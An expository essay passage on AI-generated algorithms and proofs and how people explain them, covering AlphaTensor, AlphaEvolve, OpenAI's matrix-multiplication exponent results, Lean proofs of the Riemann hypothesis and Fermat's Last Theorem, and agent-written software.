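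Saving one multiplication matters because a method for small matrices also speeds up large ones, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains. A program can cut each large matrix into four blocks, combine the blocks using Strassen's seven products, and compute each of those products the same way. The number of operations for n by n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³.

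*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for such tables as a game. The player starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the problem. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. For 4 by 4 matrices, the paper's system, AlphaTensor, found a method with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. The new method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Its table has 47 rows of 48 entries, or 2,256 zeros and ones. A computer can check the table almost instantly, but it contains no explanation of why 47 multiplications are enough.

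Two mathematicians soon improved one of AlphaTensor's tables anyway. A week after the paper appeared, *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, drew attention to a short reply by Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer. In the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor had reduced the count for 5 by 5 matrices from 98 to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer started from its table and got to 95. They later described their technique in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). If two rows have the same first part a, one can rewrite them with the identity

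a·b·c + a·b′·c′ = a·(b + b′)·c + a·b′·(c′ − c)

The extra terms on the right side of the identity cancel, so the new table is correct if the old one was. After many random rewrites, two rows may agree in two of their three parts and can then be merged, which saves a multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer did not need to know why AlphaTensor's table worked, because the identity holds for any table. The table was easy to modify for the same reason it was easy to check, but modifying it did not explain why it worked.

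### Processor instructions

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaDev to write programs one processor instruction at a time, rewarding it for sorting correctly and for short or fast programs. Its program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark, and its program for sorting five has 42, four fewer than the benchmark.

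AlphaDev's programs are short enough for people to work out where the saving comes from. Suppose a program is sorting A, B and C and has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The standard method then calculates the smallest number as the minimum of all three. AlphaDev's version takes the minimum of only A and B, which gives the same result with one fewer instruction because C cannot be smaller than B.

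Google's engineers translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++ and added them to libc++, a standard library that programmers use worldwide. The trick is now a small function with a comment stating that two of its three inputs must already be in order. Sorting became up to 70 percent faster for sequences of five numbers, and about 1.7 percent faster for sequences of more than 250,000. Mankowitz and colleagues measured these gains on the C++ versions, so the translation did not remove them. Parnas described this arrangement, in which people read one form of a program and the machine runs another. The translation took little work because the programs had only a few dozen instructions.

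### A symmetry found by reading code

FunSearch uses a language model to rewrite one function inside a fixed program. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points; the largest previously known had 496. The function it found gives every point a priority, rather than listing the points in the set. The fixed part of the program then adds points in priority order, skipping any that would put three on a line.

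Reading the code also helped the team improve the lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, n. Mathematicians build cap sets in very high dimensions from smaller collections called admissible sets, and FunSearch had written a program for one with 792 vectors of twelve coordinates each. The team noticed in the code that the coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the collection unchanged. They then searched only for collections with this kind of symmetry, which made the search small enough to handle 24 coordinates. The collection they found raised the bound from 2.2180^n to 2.2202^n.

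A mathematician could in principle have found the same symmetry in a list of the 792 vectors, but the program made it easier to notice because its code handled the groups separately. In this case the comprehensible form led to a better score than the unrestricted search, which had not reached collections of that size.

### The scheduling rule in Google's data centers

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can change whole programs. Its best-documented practical result is a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, or the other way round, leaving capacity "stranded" because no job can use it. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) treat the task as bin packing in two dimensions, processor time and memory. Jobs arrive one after another, so the scheduler cannot sort them first.

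For each job and machine, let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let m be the same ratio for memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favor machines on which the job would take up a small share of the free capacity. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ, so they favor machines whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's needs.

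Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 processors, 40 GB | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.4 |
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 processors, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The rule picks the first machine. On the third, the job would leave 2 processors with 72 gigabytes, and much of that memory would probably go unused.

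An engineer can also use the formula to predict what happens in cases nobody has simulated. For example, if one ratio is more than about 3.7 times the other, the last two terms add up to more than 4. A perfectly balanced machine that can hold the job never has a total above 4, so the unbalanced machine will rank below all such machines, however full they are. The engineer can also see a possible fault, since a job that requested no memory would cause a division by zero. To make balance count for less, the engineer could multiply the last two terms by a number below 1.

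AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and tested candidates in a simulator with past workloads. The team tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then deployed it in all its data centers. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. The scheduler applies the rule only to machines that can run the job, so a bad score could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine too small for it.

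Google had considered deep reinforcement learning as an alternative. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which they consider essential for a system this important. They give no figures for the alternative and do not say how much effort went into it, so the comparison does not establish what is lost by requiring comprehensible code. Still, engineers choosing between these two options gave up no performance by taking the readable one. A plausible reason is that the rule depends on only two ratios, which leaves a neural network few complicated patterns to exploit.

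Some of AlphaEvolve's other results are less readable. It sped up part of a language model by 32 percent by editing compiler-generated code, which developers do not normally edit by hand. Human experts had to confirm that the result was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also wrote a search program that found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The program's source code describes the search, but the multiplication algorithm it found is again a table of coefficients. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, later used known symmetries of the problem to convert the table into one that needs no complex numbers.

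### Source code that experts could not explain

FunSearch had also written rules for a version of bin packing where each item must go into a bin as soon as it arrives. On one set of tests with 5,000 items, the standard best-fit rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it, used 3.98 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum. FunSearch's rule used 0.68 percent more. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that FunSearch's rule uses the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise tends to leave more room, which avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

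That explanation covers the rule's general behaviour but not each line of code. One of the published rules, about half a dozen lines long, adds up several fractions involving squares and cubes, changes the sign of some results, and then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Any programmer can follow these steps, but it is much harder to say why a bin's score should depend on whichever bin comes before it, or whether the rule would still work without that step.

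Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analyzed the LLM-generated rules and found them largely opaque even to experts in the field, although anyone can read the code. They used what they learned to design their own rules for the same kinds of test. These were simpler and easier to interpret, performed better, and worked on a wider range of cases. They concluded that the test problems were fairly easy and that researchers had not studied them before, so beating the standard rules was weaker evidence of a discovery than it seemed.

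Two specialists judged the code opaque, but they did not test how well other readers could predict or modify it. The search had stopped at a complicated rule even though a simpler and better one existed, so requiring an understandable rule would again not have reduced performance. Finding the simpler rule did require people to study the machine's version closely.

Van Stein and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on automated algorithm design is mentioned above, propose making part of that work routine. Benchmarks would measure how much each component and setting of an algorithm contributes to its performance, and relate the results to features of the problem. For the bin-packing rule, engineers could remove the step that subtracts the neighboring score and rerun the tests on several kinds of data. If the number of bins stayed the same, they could leave the step out. If the number rose for only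 one kind of data, they would know that the step matters for that kind. The proposal is a research agenda, so it is still unknown how much computing time it would take and how much it would help readers.

### A new exponent for matrix multiplication

Theorists who study matrix multiplication care mainly about the exponent ω, the smallest power of n that describes how the work grows for very large n by n matrices, up to arbitrarily small margins. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and Strassen's method shows that it is at most 2.81. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reports that decades of refinements had lowered the upper bound to 2.371339 before a project that used AlphaEvolve lowered it to 2.371177.

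In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. The preprint is dated October 2, but the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), places its release on October 6, when OpenAI published several hundred results at once. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the next day, he says that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. She found the paper proving it so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that even experts found most of the papers hard to read. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow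 asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

The matrix proof also left readers without an algorithm they could run. Pass explains that it established the exponent, and so the existence of a faster method, without constructing the algorithms that achieve it.

### How outside researchers explained the faster method

By November 9, at least eight researchers or teams outside OpenAI had simplified, re-proved or extended the result. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version whose main steps fit on a page.

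The schoolbook method takes *ab* multiplications to multiply a polynomial with *a* coefficients (3 + 2*z* has two) by one with *b* coefficients. The product has only *a* + *b* − 1 coefficients, so one can find them by evaluating both polynomials at that many points, multiplying the two values at each point, and fitting a polynomial to the results. If additions and multiplications by fixed constants aren't counted, two polynomials with 100 coefficients each need 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

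The next step is to measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from a polynomial multiplication. Call this amount P(a, b), on a scale where P(1, b) = b. Doğan and colleagues prove two rules about it:

- As b increases, each additional coefficient adds no more to P than the one before.
- P(a, 4a − 1) is at least three times P(a, a), because one long multiplication contains three short ones.

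Going from b = a to b = 4a − 1 takes 3a − 1 steps and raises P by at least 2P(a, a). By the first rule, the first step is at least as large as the average, so it raises P by a fraction of at least 2/(3a − 1), or about 2/(3a). Lengthening the other polynomial by one coefficient has about the same effect, so lengthening both raises P by a fraction of about 4/(3a). A quantity that grows at this rate is proportional to a^(4/3).

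P(a, a) also has an upper limit, because the polynomial multiplication needs only 2a − 1 ordinary multiplications and cannot yield more matrix multiplication than they can. On the chosen scale, this limit is (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For a^(4/3) to stay within it for every a, 4/3 can be at most 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

Both rules rely on an idea from OpenAI's proof. When several multiplications share one input, the amounts of matrix multiplication they contain can be added up, even though the multiplications are not independent. After isolating this idea, Doğan and colleagues applied it to a small construction that Strassen published in 1987 and obtained the inequality 4 ≥ 6^(ω/3). This puts ω below 2.32112, which already improves on every bound from before OpenAI's work. Specialists had known the construction for almost 40 years but had lacked this way of using it.

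Pass turned the existence proof into an explicit algorithm. Part of his construction multiplies one polynomial A by many others, P₁ to P_(c+1). It does this by multiplying A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, and so on. Shifting and adding the results cancels everything except AP₁ and a shifted copy of AP_(c+1). If c is large enough, these two do not overlap, so the algorithm can read off AP₁ directly and then recover the other products one at a time from the differences. Pass fits part of one more product into the gap of zeros between the two. The construction therefore gets c + 2 outputs from c multiplications, although each multiplication involves slightly longer polynomials.

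Repeating this in many variables gives an algorithm for matrices with any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10, the exponent is about 2.367, which is below the old record, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm has no practical use because its constant factors are, according to Pass, enormous. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit method.

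Other researchers tested how widely the proof's ideas apply. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers, and Houxi Lü's *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication* (2026) extends the key step to other number systems, including the arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Uznański's *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (2026) covers matrices that are not square, and *Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds* (2026) applies the same step to a different family of problems. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4, so going lower would require new ingredients.

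Specialists took weeks to explain the result. The exposition by Amanov and colleagues is dated October 22, 16 days after OpenAI's release. Shpilka's followed on October 27, the constructive proof by Pass on October 30, and the simplified proof by Doğan and colleagues on November 9. The explained versions achieve the same exponent as the original and apply more widely, so making the result understandable did not worsen the score.

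The matrix proof was probably easier to explain than Thompson's circuit because every step was written down and because it combined objects that specialists already knew, such as polynomial multiplication and Strassen's theory from the 1980s. ChatGPT also helped Doğan and colleagues understand OpenAI's argument. Specialists may have chosen to study this proof early because the problem was famous, so the hundreds of other results released with it may not be explained as quickly.

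### The proof that nothing faster exists

On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, so no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, applying it repeatedly would shrink a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually be smaller than the minimum size that companion papers prove for such networks.

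The preprint is 111 pages long and relies on other new manuscripts, so specialists have much more to absorb than they did with the October proof. OpenAI also supplied a proof of the exponent checked by computer in the language Lean, so people can rely on the answer before they understand why it is true. Algorithm designers now know that searching for a smaller exponent is pointless, though they can still look for methods with smaller constant factors. Amanov and colleagues had explained the number 9/4, but only for algorithms built from the October ingredients. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that understanding the new solutions might take years.

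## Machine-checked proofs too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was far too long for anyone to read.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane, apart from known exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

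Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files but published no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). He had drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### How a computer checks a proof

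Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In ordinary prose, a mathematician can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2k and 2m and pointing out that their sum is 2(k + m). In Lean, each step must follow from a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem, such as the distributive law. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts them all, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter who found the proof or whether anyone has read it.

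The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one people meant to prove, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when the exponent n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and get no error message. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The kernel would reject any proof of it, but a person has to notice the mistake in the statement.

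A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to catch, because the kernel will accept its proof. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

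Even reading a theorem's statement can be a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

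### The four criteria

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its main library of checked mathematics, answered all four for Alpöge's proof within a day. They explain their reasons in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. The formal statement has to be right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
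2. The code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement, and not a different one with the same name. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

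People had to read mathematics only for the first criterion, where the statement is two lines long, and computers did the rest. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the raw proof fills 61.6 gigabytes and that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check it on a large machine.

The fourth criterion calls for several checkers because any one of them may have a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, did check that part but had an unrelated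 bug, so it accepted the false proof too. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving the report.

The Riemann proof also passed two newer checkers, which offer stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the first, con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. The software that runs con-leche could still contain a bug, so Breitner created the second checker by using AI to translate con-leche into another programming language. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

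### Maps of the proof

The original code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. Within days, readers had begun to publish maps of it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps:

1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. The proof shows that suitable combinations of them stay below roughly the square root of x throughout some very long stretches of numbers. A stretch that starts at 10,000 runs to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
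2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that limit, so there are none.
3. Apart from the known exceptions, the zeros lie symmetrically on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

A mathematician can follow the second and third steps fairly easily. The first is harder because the limit comes from a long construction that draws on several advanced areas of number theory.

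Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a guide with the help of three AI systems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he calls it a work in progress. The November 22 version is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It breaks the main inequality down into thirteen assumptions in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for these. Thompson and Layzell's account of the evolved circuit had a similar gap, since they could explain everything except how the circuit kept time.

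Other maps are less reliable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive chart, shows every file as a rectangle and colors it by field of mathematics. A program guessed each file's field from the names used in the code, and its guesses matched a language model's reading of the files only about half the time.

A specialist would have less to learn than the number of lines suggests. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes a volunteer project to trim the code. The project found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of it, though that is still more than a million lines. The rest builds the tools for the argument, and many of these come from established theories that a paper could cite in a sentence each but that nobody had yet written in Lean.

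The proof also draws on unusually many fields of mathematics. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than those of any other proof in the set. Zador is not a mathematician and warns that the map was generated automatically. But if it is roughly right, few people will know enough to read the whole proof, however well someone writes it up.

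### A compact edition and a readable one

On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted two much shorter versions. He published them together as lsernau's *grh-lean* and describes the project there as "A short Lean 4 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis". Like the original, both editions also prove a generalized form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein confirms that the theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's, and that six kernels accepted the compact edition. Jay gives more detailed counts from the project's documentation:

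| Edition | Lines of code | All lines, including comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The two new editions allow an unusually direct measurement of how much readability adds to a proof's length, because the same team wrote both with the same AI, and both prove the same theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, about 295 percent more than the compact edition's 76,000. It also has about 140,000 more lines of comments and blank space, but most of its extra length comes from the additional 224,000 lines of code.

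The added length matters little in practice. Both editions establish the theorems with the same certainty, so the readable one needs only some extra storage and computing time. It is also 36 times shorter than the original, which means most of the original's length did not help readers. The 295 percent is only an estimate, because nobody knows how short either kind of proof could be.

It is also unclear how well people can understand the readable edition. It has a clearer structure, extensive documentation and a navigation guide, but Claude wrote all of the text, and nobody has tested what readers learn from it. Jay reported on November 26 that, according to the documentation, no mathematician had yet read the whole proof and there was no accompanying paper.

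A shorter proof can be harder to understand. Lean has commands that automatically search for the steps of a routine argument. One of them can prove in a single line that the sum of two even numbers is even, without showing the reader that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Writing out the steps takes several lines but shows why the statement is true. Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to have as few lines as possible, so they had a reason to use one-line automated proofs whenever they could.

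Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This assumes that a line of the compact edition would take up as much space in prose as a line of the original. The estimate is probably too low, because the team may have packed more of the argument into each line.

Sernau has revealed only part of how he shortened the proof. He replaced definitions with their full contents, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument, then simplified it and packed it into definitions again. This exposed repetition that had been hard to see when spread across separate files. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Deleting unused code could not have made the proof this short, since the volunteers had found that it would remove at most about 8 percent, and even their trimmed version never compiled.

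The new editions make the proof easier to study, even before anyone fully understands them. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the new code takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. A mathematician can therefore change a step and find out the same day whether the proof still works. Alpöge released the original without a licence, but the new code has an open-source licence, so anyone may modify and share it.

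### Fermat's Last Theorem

Three months earlier, Claude had produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem almost as long as the original Riemann proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents proved 29,511 theorems over about eleven days in August 2026. The code ran to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated filler. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

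In this case, people already had a proof they could read. Andrew Wiles published the first in 1995, and Claude followed a simplified version by three other mathematicians. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long, so there are about 100,000 lines of Lean for each page. The Lean code is so much longer because it has to prove everything that Mathlib does not already contain, while a paper can skip obvious steps and cite earlier work.

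Someone who wants to know why Fermat's Last Theorem is true can read the papers, so it matters much less that the code is unreadable. The code adds certainty. According to Anthropic, Wiles first presented his proof in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. Lean would not have accepted the proof until he had filled the gap. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But he told Anthropic that the same techniques will find errors in published work and make referees' jobs easier.

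Even with human papers for comparison, finding out which argument the proof contained required examining the code. On the sixth day, after a human reviewer's remark, Claude reread the finished part of the proof that uses the mathematician Barry Mazur's work. It concluded that this part followed an argument Mazur published in 1977, not the 1978 one that Claude thought people usually cite. Anthropic has not independently verified Claude's comments of this kind.

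No such papers exist for the Riemann hypothesis. Until someone writes them, the proof's new ideas are available only in code and in partial guides like Rubinstein's.

### What an unexplained proof is worth

On one view, the mathematics is finished once the checkers accept a proof. The software engineer Adam Langley argues in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) that once a statement is correct, it matters in principle only that a proof exists, not what it contains. He is writing about software, and he allows two exceptions. Programmers have to adapt a proof when the program changes, which is easier if the proof is well organized, and a very complicated proof can use too much of the checker's memory.

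The Riemann hypothesis fits this view well in some respects. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume it. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption wherever the certified theorems cover it, without reading any of the 17 million lines. Without needing to understand Alpöge's proof, volunteers have also combined it with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

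But a theorem whose proof nobody understands can be used only as stated. The generalized form covers only Dirichlet L-functions, while many papers assume the hypothesis for broader families of functions. Someone who understood the proof could judge which steps would work for those families, and perhaps see how to replace the others. Lean can check an attempted extension but does not show how to construct one.

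On the other view, this kind of insight is the main benefit of a proof. Maier describes mathematics as a body of explanations that others can build on, and wrote that as of November 22, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain this proof from beginning to end. Zador reports that many mathematicians call such proofs "sterile" because they answer the question without giving anyone new understanding. Anthropic itself says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven specialists in computer-checked mathematics, supports translating the whole subject into Lean but warns that a rushed, badly done effort would probably do lasting damage.

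"Sterile" may prove too harsh, because a formal proof can help people make progress with an argument they do not understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle and said Lean had helped the team find its way through. However, the team could start from Scholze's own written argument, while readers of the Riemann proof have only a four-page note by its author.

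The 2027 rules for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors would struggle to make a good video about an argument that none of them can follow, though a video cannot guarantee that the audience will understand. If a journal had required a video covering the whole argument, Alpöge could not have submitted the Riemann proof on the day he released it.

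## Software written by coding agents

Unlike a proof, which can stay as it is once a checker has accepted it, most software has to keep changing, so somebody or something must understand it well enough to change it. By February 2026, a small team at OpenAI had built a software product of about a million lines, all written by the company's coding agent, Codex, including the tests and documentation. (A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results.) In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) explains that the team ruled out writing code by hand to learn what engineers need to build when they no longer write code.

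A team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed batches of changes) in five months. Lopopolo puts the average at 3.5 per engineer per day. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built a hand-written version for comparison. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

People can review the changes but do not have to, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is an average of about 670 lines each, so an engineer who read every change would have to read more than 2,300 lines a day.

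Codex imitates the code already in the project, including the bad parts, so poor solutions spread. At first the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working time, cleaning up, but this was not enough. The engineers then wrote down mechanical rules. For example, agents must use shared tools instead of writing their own versions, and they must not guess the format of incoming data. Background agents now search for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

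Lopopolo says the team does not know how well the structure of a system written entirely by agents will hold up over years, or where human judgment helps most. In *Harness Engineering*, a commentary from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2026) points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also finds plenty in the account about keeping the code tidy, but no explanation of how the team checks that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents that operate the product to reproduce bugs and confirm fixes, but gives no figures for how many faults reach users.

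### Code that agents can read

Lopopolo writes that the code is "optimized first for Codex's legibility". In many respects this helps people too. Each area of the product has the same fixed layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. Linters, programs that check code against rules, enforce this structure along with naming conventions and limits on file size. An agent can attend to only so much text at once, so it benefits from dividing code into modules as Parnas recommended for human programmers. The team also moved design decisions from chat threads into the project's files, where Codex can see them, which would help a new employee as well.

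Code that is legible to agents can also be less legible to people. The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public software library instead of using the library, as with a helper that limits how many tasks run at the same time. Codex can inspect every line of the new helper, but a developer who already knows the public version has to learn another one. An agent can also reread the documentation at the start of every task, which few people would do. Lopopolo accepts that the code does not always match human preferences in style, provided it is correct, maintainable and legible to future runs of Codex. The code's intended reader is therefore an agent, and Lopopolo does not report any test of how well people can follow it.

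### Speed, complexity and erosion

The OpenAI account covers one team with unusual resources. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) provides broader evidence from open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in these projects with the change over the same period in projects that did not adopt Cursor. Adopters added about 28.6 percent more lines of code on average, but the gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. Warnings from static analysers, which look for likely problems without running the code, rose by 30.3 percent, and a measure of complexity rose by 41.6 percent. Both increases persisted. According to the study, its results may not apply to newer agents or to commercial software.

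*SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark published in March 2026, tests how agents perform when they build on their own work. It contains 36 programming problems whose requirements grow in stages, with 196 checkpoints in total. No agent solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best passed 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. The benchmark also measures verbosity (the share of redundant code) and erosion (how much complexity is concentrated in a few places). Instructions to write better code improved the first version, but quality then declined at the same rate as without them.

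*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) also reports that erosion increased in 77 percent of the runs and that the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source projects. Across thirteen models that Kadam tested in the autumn of 2026, those that succeeded more often on long programming tasks tended to show less erosion on this benchmark, with a correlation of −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

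### Experiments on developers' understanding

Complexity measures are only indirect evidence of whether people can work with the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easily developers can extend AI-assisted code in *Echoes of AI*, a study with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. The team then randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting versions without AI. Whether the previous developer had used AI made no significant difference to the new participants' speed or the quality of their code.

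In an experiment by Borg and colleagues, AI assistance reduced the median time in the first phase by 30.7 percent without making the next developer's work measurably harder. They ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. The first group of developers had probably read much of the code they submitted, but developers today may not.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports on how well people know code they have just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java program alone, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. They did not know that a test would follow. The experimenter then planted small faults, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both of their programs and in a finished solution to the third task, and the participants had to find them.

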